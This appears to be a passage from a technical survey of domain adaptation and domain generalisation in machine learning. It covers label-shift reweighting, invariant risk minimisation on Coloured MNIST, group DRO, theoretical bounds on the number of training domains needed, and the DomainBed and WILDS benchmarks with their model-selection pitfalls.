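$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\ell\,\big] + d_{\mathrm{supp}} + \eta.$$

- The first term is a weighted source error, where $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(z)$ is the target density divided by the source density wherever the source density is above a chosen level, and 1 elsewhere.
- The second term, $d_{\mathrm{supp}}$, is the extra probability that the target has in regions where the source has few examples.
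- The third, $\eta$, is the extra error that arises because the same representation can have different labels in the two domains.

This bound describes the danger more precisely than $\lambda$ does, but a developer still cannot measure the danger, because they can estimate the first two terms but not $\eta$. For a perfect source classifier in the one-dimensional example, the first two terms are 0 and $\eta$ is 1.

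To test the argument about coverage, Johansson and colleagues used all of MNIST as the source and removed digit classes from the target one at a time. Ordinary source training should do well here, because the source contains every kind of image in the target. Domain-adversarial training became steadily worse as they removed more classes. When the target was MNIST-M, which places the digits on photographic backgrounds, adaptation helped when few classes were missing, but eventually did no better than source training as more classes went missing.

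They then froze the adapted representation and refitted the classifier with target labels. The refitted classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on labelled target data throughout. The representation had therefore kept most of the information about the digits, and the errors came mainly from placing target digits where the source classifier expected other digits. Loss of information is a risk in theory, but it explains little of the harm in this experiment.

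### Matching class by class

The main reply to these results is to match each class separately. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, look for a representation in which ill patients at the source resemble ill patients at the target, and healthy patients resemble healthy ones, while the proportions may differ. They call this condition generalised label shift:

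$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs for each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is false when, for example, one domain has photographs of dogs and the other has sketches. When label frequencies differ, a representation usually cannot match the domains both as a whole and class by class. Luo and Ren (2024) proved in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that this is possible only if the distribution of some class is a linear combination of the distributions of the others.

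The target has no labels, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues match classes indirectly. They estimate a weight for each class, $w_y = p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, and match the target to a source reweighted with these weights. They calculate the weights from the classifier's error rates on the source and its predictions on the target. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of ill patients at the source and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. If it flags 83% of patients at the target, the share $q$ who are ill there satisfies $0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.83$, so $q$ is 90%. If half the source patients are ill, the weights are 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. They repeat this estimate during training.

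If generalised label shift holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class, but this condition is hard to ensure. Estimating the class weights assumes that the classifier's error rates for each class are the same in both domains, which is not known in advance. Matching the reweighted source to the target guarantees the condition only if each class occupies its own region of the representation, and the same region in both domains, which is most of what adaptation was supposed to achieve. In the one-dimensional example, both classes are equally common in both domains, so the estimated weights are 1 and the match is perfect, but the errors still add up to 1.

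Reweighting helped considerably when Tachet des Combes and colleagues created the problem it addresses by keeping only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. They obtained the target accuracies below, in per cent. "Digits" is the average for MNIST to USPS and USPS to MNIST.

| Training | Digits | Digits, classes unbalanced | VisDA | VisDA, classes unbalanced | Office-Home, classes unbalanced |
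|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| Domain-adversarial | 93.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| Reweighted, estimated weights | 94.9 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Reweighted, true weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 60.9 |

Unbalancing the digits lowered the adversarial method's accuracy by 10 points and the unadapted network's by less than 2. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of that benefit came from reweighting the matching step rather than the classifier's own loss. However, these figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Selecting that point requires target labels, and reporting only the best accuracy hides the decline that Zhao and colleagues observed.

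In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, using no target labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods on images, text and tables, covering 560 source-target pairs with varying label frequencies. Most methods beat training on source data alone when the label frequencies were similar, but on images nearly all did worse than that baseline when the frequencies differed severely. These included self-training and test-time adaptation, which do not match domains. The reweighted methods of Tachet des Combes and colleagues improved on the originals but often did worse than the baseline too.

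Garg and colleagues found that a simpler correction worked better. They balanced the source classes and, before each pass through the data, used the model's current predictions to draw a roughly balanced target sample. After training, they estimated the target's label frequencies and adjusted the classifier to match. For example, if a classifier trained on balanced data gives a patient a 40% chance of being ill, and 90% of target patients are ill, the adjusted chance is (0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86%. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when label frequencies differed greatly between source and target, and changed it by less than half a point when they were the same. No adaptation method was best in every case, and on text, training on source data and making only the final adjustment worked best overall.

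### Predicting and limiting the harm

More recent methods also match domains selectively rather than as a whole. The reason is especially clear in object counting, where one set of images may show much denser crowds than another. Removing that difference would remove what the model has to predict. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) therefore matches features only within comparable conditions, which it has to estimate on the target from pseudo-labels. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) matches inputs and labels jointly when some classes occur in only one domain. It also depends on pseudo-labels, and can match the wrong classes if they are incorrect.

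Other work relaxes the assumptions about how the data change. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes a general conditional shift, in which label frequencies and the appearance of each class can change at the same time. An input may become more or less common within its class, but only by a factor that is the same for every class.

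A developer could also try to avoid a bad pairing of source and target before adapting. *PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) proposes a score that needs only a pretrained network, labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The score is the average of $(d_2-d_1)/d_2$ over the target images, where $d_1$ is an image's distance to the nearest source class and $d_2$ its distance to the second nearest. Distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6, a fairly clear assignment, while 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.2. Across four image collections, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy after adaptation, compared with 0.37 for closeness in MMD and 0.04 for a measure based on how well a classifier separates the domains.

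The correlation of 0.83 is partly due to easy collections scoring higher than hard ones. Within single collections, it was between 0.44 and 0.76. It was lowest for images that often contain several objects, where an image can be close to a class that is present but is not its label. The score treats the nearest class as the correct one, so it would also miss when classes have swapped places. It predicts accuracy after adaptation, not whether adaptation improves on the original model, so a low score does not by itself indicate negative transfer.

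Harm from adaptation is hard to predict, even in cases that look easy. *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (2026) combines several source models to detect fake faces made by new generators. Adaptation slightly reduced performance on three generators, not all of which had been poorly detected before. The suggested cause is that weaker source models outweigh stronger ones when the target is very different from the sources. For one generator that animates faces from audio, only one of the five source models had been trained on audio-driven fakes.

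## Domain generalisation when the target is unseen

Domain generalisation trains a single fixed model that has to work on target domains not used in training. It addresses cases such as a company that sells a diagnostic model to many hospitals and cannot adapt it to customers it does not yet have.

### Average and worst-case performance

Blanchard, Lee and Scott formulated the problem in 2011 for a medical task, classifying the cells in blood samples. Each patient is a domain, and the label might record whether a cell is a lymphocyte. In the general version given by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, the training domains are random draws from a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over domains, and the target is one more draw. The aim is a low average error over such draws:

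$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\varepsilon_D(h)\big].$$

In the original formulation, the model also received the distribution of the new patient's unlabelled cells, so it could classify the same cell differently in different patients. Most later methods predict from the input alone.

A second reading of the problem asks for a low error on the worst domain in a set $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal{G}}\ \varepsilon_D(h).$$

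Average error across domains can differ greatly from error in the worst domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of domains and 100% error in the rest. They study an intermediate aim, which is to keep error to at most $\tau$ in all but a small share $\gamma$ of domains.

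A good average does put some limit on how many domains can go badly. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use a standard inequality to show that, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, the error in a randomly drawn domain is at most

$$\text{average error} + s\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error across domains. With an average error of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, at least 95% of domains have an error below about 32%. For 99% of domains, the limit rises to about 60%.

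No method can serve every possible target. If a yes-or-no classifier has an error of 5% in one domain, its error is 95% in a domain with the same inputs and the opposite labels. The average reading assumes that the target comes from the same distribution over domains as the training data, so such reversals are as rare in use as in training. The worst-case reading needs an explicit limit on $\mathcal{G}$, and researchers choose different limits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that the causes of the label keep the same average effect on it, while almost everything else may change. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, require every domain to stay near the average of all domains. They measure the difference from the average by a number $C$, which is 1 for a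 domain identical to the average and 4 for a domain spread evenly over a quarter of it. Dwork and colleagues assume only that some available classifier has a reasonably low error in every domain.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues used the MNIST digits to build Coloured MNIST, a small test in which ordinary training learns the wrong feature.

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
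2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Colour images with label 1 red and images with label 0 green, then swap the colour of a random share of images: 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. When colour and shape disagree in the pooled training data, colour is more often right, so ERM has every reason to follow colour. Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

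| Training | Training domains | Reversed test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

The label frequencies stay the same, but the mix of colours within each class changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this a correlation shift in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*.

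Matching the overall distribution of representations across domains would not stop a model from relying on colour, because about half the images are red in every domain. A representation that keeps only colour therefore already has nearly the same distribution in all three. Matching class by class could work, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, because the training domains differ in how often each class is red but not in the shapes of its digits. This would fail if the mix of digits within each class also changed between domains.

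### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation that has the same relation to the label in every training domain. More exactly, a single classifier $\Omega$ on top of the representation $\Phi$ has to be the best possible one in each domain separately. With $R_e$ for the average loss in training domain $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\Omega} \sum_e R_e(\Omega\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega\in\arg\min_{\Omega'} R_e(\Omega'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

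Colour fails the condition because a red image has label 1 with a probability of about 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, so the best classifier based on colour differs between them. Shape meets the condition because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both domains.

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this version too hard to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a model $f$ on a simpler objective called IRMv1:

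$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Multiplying the model's output by $w$ makes its predictions more or less confident. If a small change in $w$ would lower the loss in some domain, the model is not optimal there and incurs a penalty. For example, a colour classifier fitted to the pooled data is 85% confident in each prediction, which is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second. The derivatives of its loss with respect to $w$ are about 0.087 and −0.087. A shape classifier with 75% confidence has no penalty. However, the colour classifier has the lower ordinary loss, 0.42 per domain against 0.56, so the shape classifier has the lower total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

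*Fishr* (2021) reports that the experiment used a much larger weight, about 91,257, found by a random search over 50 trials. The need for such tuning is a serious weakness when the target is unseen. If the developer chooses settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, the search favours models that rely on colour, because colour also improves accuracy on those images.

Li, Wu and colleagues address both training and validation. They first train a network to predict which domain an image came from, given its class label. On Coloured MNIST, the network can do this by using whether the colour agrees with the label, so it learns to extract colour. They then pair each image with one that has a similar extracted feature but the opposite label, such as a red image labelled 1 with a red image labelled 0, so that colour can't predict the label within a pair. ERM trained on these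 pairs, and validated on pairs built the same way, reached 69.7% accuracy in the reversed domain.

### When invariance in training does not last

Two training domains suffice for Coloured MNIST, but the theoretical guarantee generally requires more. Arjovsky and colleagues proved it for linear models with roughly $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied training domains, where $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ is the rank of the representation, but could not prove a comparable result for nonlinear models. With 10 features, the linear guarantee requires 7 domains for a representation of rank 5 and 19 for one of rank 1.

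The best-known critique of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). According to the summary in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022), IRM can keep spurious features, whose relation to the label changes between domains, unless there are more training domains than such features. Coloured MNIST meets this condition because it has one spurious feature and two training domains.

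With a second spurious feature, a classifier can satisfy the IRM condition and still fail in a new domain. Suppose that each image also has a thick or thin border, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first training domain and 80% in the second, the reverse of the figures for colour. Neither feature alone has an invariant relationship with the label, but the number of these features that point to label 1 does. In both domains, the probability that the label is 1 is about 97% when both features point to it and 50% when only one does. A classifier that follows colour and border when they agree, and shape when they do not, satisfies the IRM condition and is right 91.5% of the time in training. If colour and border each agree with the label only 10% of the time in a new domain, it is right 14.5% of the time. Real photographs have many incidental features, such as background, lighting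 and camera, and the usual benchmarks have only a few training domains.

The critique concludes that, for nonlinear representations, IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard" ERM. This is too strong as a claim about every nonlinear problem, since IRM beat ERM by almost 50 points on Coloured MNIST with a nonlinear network. But it is a sound warning that invariance on the training domains guarantees little about a target domain that differs from all of them.

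Even the success on Coloured MNIST depends on details. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swaps the roles of the two features, making colour reliable and the digit spurious. The abstract problem is unchanged, but IRMv1 failed most clearly on this version. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that most generalisation methods failed on the original version because they achieved invariance only across the training domains. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, stronger invariance extended to the unseen hospitals but made the representations of their images less useful for classification.

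### Optimising for the worst training domain

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the worst-case aim directly to the training domains:

$$\min_f\ \max_e\ R_e(f).$$

The algorithm keeps raising the weight of the domains with the highest loss. This helps when a small, difficult domain would otherwise count for little in the pooled average.

Group DRO should fail on Coloured MNIST. The colour classifier's errors in the two training domains are 20% and 10%, so its worst-domain error is 20%, while the shape classifier's error is 25% in both. Group DRO therefore selects the colour classifier. It would select the shape classifier only if colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time in at least one training domain.

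Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild technical conditions, the solution to the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some fixed set of weights on the domains. Reweighting the two training domains can produce any agreement between colour and label from 80% to 90%, but never 10%. Group DRO therefore protects against changes in the mixture of known domains but offers little protection against other changes.

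Finer groups can change the result. If the developer records the colour of each image and makes a group for every combination of colour and label, the colour classifier misclassifies every image in two of the four groups. The shape classifier has an error of 25% in all four, so group DRO now selects the shape classifier. However, the developer has to identify the misleading feature first.

### Simulating new domains

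Data augmentation creates additional domains by transforming the training images while keeping their labels. With $t$ for a random transformation from a chosen collection $\mathcal{T}$, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell(f(t(x)),y)\big].$$

A stricter version of augmentation replaces the average loss over transformations with the maximum, so the model trains on the most difficult one. Unlike IRM and group DRO, augmentation can work with a single source domain. Source-only restriction simulates domains in a similar way, but trains the model to fail on them.

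For Coloured MNIST, the right transformation is to recolour each image at random. Colour then carries no information about the label, and the best remaining rule is to classify by shape. Random recolouring should perform about as well as the greyscale model, which removes colour altogether and scores 73.0%, compared with 66.9% for IRM.

Recolouring works here because the developer already knows that colour is irrelevant. Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish augmentation, which imposes known invariances, from IRM, which is meant to discover unknown ones. Random rotation or blurring would leave the link between colour and label intact, so a model trained with ERM would still learn it. Recolouring can also harm a model that needs colour, such as one that judges whether tomatoes are ripe.

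### How many training domains are needed

More images from the same domains cannot replace more domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales prove this kind of limit for the average reading. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ for every model in the class $\mathcal{F}$:

$$R_{\mathcal{P}}(f) - \hat R(f) \;\le\; B(n) + B(mn), \qquad \text{where}\quad B(k) = 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}} + 2\mathcal{R}_k(\mathcal{F}).$$

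Here $R_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the expected loss on a new domain and $\hat R$ is the average training loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_k$ measures how well models in the class can fit random noise on $k$ examples. $B(n)$ depends on the number of domains but not on the number of examples in each. At 95% confidence, its square-root term alone is about 2.6 for three domains, so the bound is useless for losses that cannot exceed 1. The term falls to 0.44 for 100 domains and 0.14 for 1,000.

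Dwork and colleagues characterise how many training domains are needed to learn a classifier with low error in nearly all domains. Their measure, the domain shattering dimension, depends on both the available classifiers and the possible domains. A set of domains is shattered, with margin $\alpha$ at threshold $\tau$, if for every subset some classifier has error below $\tau-\alpha$ in the domains of that subset and above $\tau$ in the rest of the set. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. If $d$ is large, low error in the domains seen so far gives little information about error in the others.

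For example, in a two-domain version of Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first domain and 10% of the time in the second. With $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.04$, a classifier that follows colour succeeds only in the first domain, and one that predicts the opposite of colour succeeds only in the second. A classifier that follows shape succeeds in both, and one that predicts the opposite of shape fails in both. These four classifiers shatter the pair of domains, so the dimension is 2.

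Their algorithm chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains, as group DRO does. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains where its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

provided that some available classifier does somewhat better than $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain. Doubling the number of domains therefore roughly halves the guaranteed share of failures. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general, although it applies to a slightly enlarged family of domains and a stricter error threshold.

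Dwork and colleagues also show that $d$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. But $d$ can be far smaller, and is at most 1 if all the domains are similar enough. Each domain must still supply on the order of $(v+\log(n/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples, enough to estimate every classifier's error to within $\epsilon$. The main practical difficulty is that $d$, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

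The guarantee also requires the training domains to be a random sample of the possible ones. Suppose that colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in nine domains out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the relationship is reversed. The chance that a random sample contains no reversed domain is 81% with two training domains and 4% with thirty. Once the sample includes a reversed domain, the worst-case algorithm selects shape. Pooled ERM still selects colour, even with unlimited data, because colour's average error is 22.5% and shape's is 25%. Colour is the right choice for minimising average error, but it is wrong 90% of the time in a reversed domain.

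Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that such theories treat a new domain too much like a new data point. Their bound adds a term that depends on how far domains differ from their average and on the curvature of the representation space. However, they assume that a given representation has the same correct label in every domain. On Coloured MNIST, this is plausible only after the representation has discarded colour, which is the difficult part of the task.

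### When pooling is enough and when domain information helps

Across standard image benchmarks, carefully tuned ERM is hard to beat, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with different information. A pooled classifier receives only the input $x$. A domain-informed classifier also receives metadata $m$ about the domain, such as a description of the image style or a sample of unlabelled inputs. A classifier with full information knows the domain exactly. More information cannot raise the lowest achievable error, so

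$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \ge R^*_{\text{informed}} \ge R^*_{\text{full}}.$$

All three are equal if one rule is optimal in every domain. This is roughly true of object recognition, where a picture of a dog should get the label "dog" whether it is a photograph or a sketch. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of Coloured MNIST where it also holds, because the complete image has the same relation to the label in every domain. In such cases pooled ERM has the right objective, but it can still fail if the training data contain nothing like the target. A network trained only on photographs may not learn the rule that also covers sketches, even though that rule exists.

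Domain information has a guaranteed benefit under posterior drift, where the best answer for the same input varies between domains. Zhu and colleagues describe this with two numbers. The most likely label always leads the second most likely by at least $\gamma$ in probability once the metadata are known, and two random draws of the metadata for the same input lead to different best answers with probability at least $\epsilon$. Then

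$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{informed}} \ge \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2}.$$

For example, half of all readers might call a sentence positive 90% of the time, and the other half call it negative 90% of the time. Here $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, so knowing a reader's type must lower the error by at least 20 percentage points. The actual reduction is 40 points, from 50% to 10%.

Zhu and colleagues trained language models on 59,235 sentences whose sentiment 1,481 people had rated on a five-point scale. Pooled ERM and group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM reached 48.1%. Adding each rater's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for traits such as age and region of upbringing, and D3G, which uses the same kind of information, reached only 54.2%. If some raters appear in both the training and the test data, a detailed profile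 could identify them, and the model might be recalling their individual habits.

Their test on Amazon product reviews is cleaner because none of the 1,334 test reviewers appeared in training. The metadata were 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Adding them raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. On PACS, where one rule should suit all four image styles, adding a text description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small pretrained network (DINOv2) and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a larger one. The smaller gain with the larger network agrees with the theory, which predicts that any benefit from metadata disappears as the model becomes flexible enough to learn the common rule.

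Coloured MNIST is one of the cases where domain information helps. A model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy, but one given the information that the colours are reversed in the test domain could use them to reach 90%. Unlabelled images would reveal the reversal, because colour and shape point to the same label in 65% and 70% of images in the training domains but in only 30% in the test domain. A model could learn to use this clue if it had enough varied training domains and received a sample of the target's inputs, as in the original 2011 formulation of domain generalisation.

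## What the generalisation benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence that ERM is hard to beat comes from DomainBed, software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare methods under identical conditions. Earlier papers used different networks, data splits and tuning, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a better method.

### DomainBed

DomainBed has seven image collections: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita, DomainNet, Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose six domains are digits turned by 0 to 75 degrees. Researchers train on all but one of a collection's domains, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every domain has been the target. For each method and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models with 20 random combinations of settings and selected one. They ran the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

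The table gives average target accuracy, in per cent, for ERM and five of the eight specialised methods. For these results, models were selected by their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
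| CORAL | 51.7 | 98.1 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD matching | 51.8 | 98.1 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| Domain-adversarial | 51.5 | 97.9 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 98.1 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than 0.2 points, and several did clearly worse on DomainNet. ERM also exceeded the best accuracies that earlier papers had reported, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning explain ERM's higher accuracy. They claim only that large improvements over ERM proved hard to get on these datasets, not that specialised methods cannot improve on it. The published version of their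 study extends the comparison to fourteen methods.

### How the selection rule can decide the ranking

DomainBed offers three rules for choosing settings.

- Training-domain validation: the developer holds back 20% of each training domain and keeps the model that is most accurate on those images. This assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: for each combination of settings, the developer trains several models, each without one of the training domains, and tests each model on the domain it lacked. The developer then retrains on all the training domains with the best settings. This assumes that the target is one more draw from the same distribution over domains.
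- Test-domain validation: the developer chooses by accuracy on labelled target images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one check for each of the 20 combinations, and do not regard the result as a valid benchmark score, since the target is supposed to be unseen.

IRM ranked eighth of nine methods by average accuracy under training-domain validation and second under test-domain validation. Most of its gain came from Coloured MNIST, where its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%, while ERM's rose from 52.0% to 58.5%. The search had therefore produced IRM models that relied less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM even with test-domain validation.

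The model-selection rule can also make a method look better than it is. On TerraIncognita, switching from training-domain to test-domain validation raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, a gain of 5.5 points with no change of method. No specialised method beat ERM there by more than 2.1 points when both used the same rule. A paper that tuned its own method on the target domain and its baseline on the training domains could therefore report a large improvement even if the two methods were identical.

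Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gave the lowest average accuracies, with 63.8% for ERM, although it seems closest to the actual task. Most of the drop came from Coloured MNIST, where ERM fell to 34.2%. That dataset has only two training domains, so each validation model trains on just one, and its accuracy is a poor guide to that of a model trained on both.

Information about the target can also enter before the search begins, if researchers choose the range of settings after seeing earlier target results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing each trained model on several target domains, because settings tuned to one target may not suit the others. In its tests on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings, choosing settings on the target gained 1.26 points for one group of three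 targets when each had its own settings, and 0.72 when all three shared them. For the other group, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 with shared settings.

### Stronger ordinary training

Ordinary training could do much better than the ERM baseline in DomainBed. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same objective but changes the training procedure. It trains until validation accuracy stops improving, instead of for a fixed number of steps, then retrains for the same length on all the source data, including the validation images. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new classifier layer alone before the rest of the network, and averages the network's weights over the course of training.

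With a ResNet-50 network, these changes raised average accuracy on the five non-MNIST collections from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best combination of specialised methods tested. The gain was about 7 points on Office-Home and DomainNet but less than 1 on VLCS. With a vision transformer, the average rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, but the pretraining also changed to DINOv2, which uses a large collection of unlabelled images, so this result does not isolate the effect of the training procedure.

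The DomainBed protocol is still in use. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for instance, uses the same five collections, a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger gains over ERM under this protocol. Its method, RC-Align, repeatedly treats one source domain as a practice target and pulls each class's representations from different domains closer together. It averages 73.0% on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, compared with 68.9% for ERM and 70.3% for CORAL.

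However, the comparison omits ERM++, whose published scores on the same four datasets average 73.4%. ERM++ starts from stronger pretrained weights, so the difference in scores does not establish which procedure is better. But a four-point lead over the 2020 version of ERM is not enough to show that a specialised method beats well-tuned ordinary training.

### WILDS and shifts that occur in use

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether the datasets in their own benchmark reflect realistic needs. Someone who wants to classify cartoons would normally label a few cartoons rather than train only on photographs. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each application to assemble ten datasets whose shifts arise in actual use.

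| Dataset | Task | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | 323 cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals |
| RxRx1 | Identify the altered gene in images of cells | 51 experimental batches |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the biological activity of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in photographs | 47 combinations of place and time |
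| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | 16 demographic groups |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | 16 years and 5 regions |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural |
| Amazon | Judge the sentiment of product reviews | 2,586 reviewers |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | 8,421 code repositories |

Some benchmarks test a model on domains absent from training, such as a new hospital. Others use test domains that all occur in training but in different proportions, and usually report accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. FMoW combines the two by testing on later years and measuring accuracy separately for each region.

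Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if models did much worse on the shifted data than on in-distribution data. They left out datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop in performance, including road scenes from different places and restaurant reviews from different users and periods. WILDS therefore measures how well methods perform under harmful shifts, but not how often real shifts are harmful.

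The size of such a drop depends on the comparison. The simplest is between accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and accuracy on the new domain. But if the new hospital's slides are blurred, part of the difference comes from harder images and would remain even after training on slides from that hospital. A better comparison tests two models on the same images, one trained without data from the target domain and one trained with it.

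In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model correctly classifies 55.3% of FMoW satellite images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. An average over regions would hide this 22.5-point gap. But the training data included both regions, so the gap could reflect fewer African examples, land uses that are harder to tell apart from above, or both.

On TerraIncognita, a benchmark of camera-trap images of animals, nearly all the error comes from the change of location. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, trained one network on three locations and tested it on the fourth, and trained another on images from all four. The first averaged 39.0% accuracy and the second 92.4%, so the animals are easy to recognise for a network that has seen the location. On DomainNet, the same comparison gives 50.5% and 70.4%,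 so the error rate is about 30% even without a shift.

Koh and colleagues found that existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gaps in WILDS. They also warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another, and cite a method that improved results on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed them on satellite images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets so that they also test adaptation. The extra data helped in some cases, but most methods that used it did not consistently beat ERM trained on the labelled data alone.

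### Whether the target is still unseen after pretraining

Nearly all these experiments start from a pretrained network, and the benchmark rules restrict only what happens after pretraining. A developer may train on sketches and test on photographs, but if the network was pretrained on a million labelled photographs, the test domain is not really new to it.

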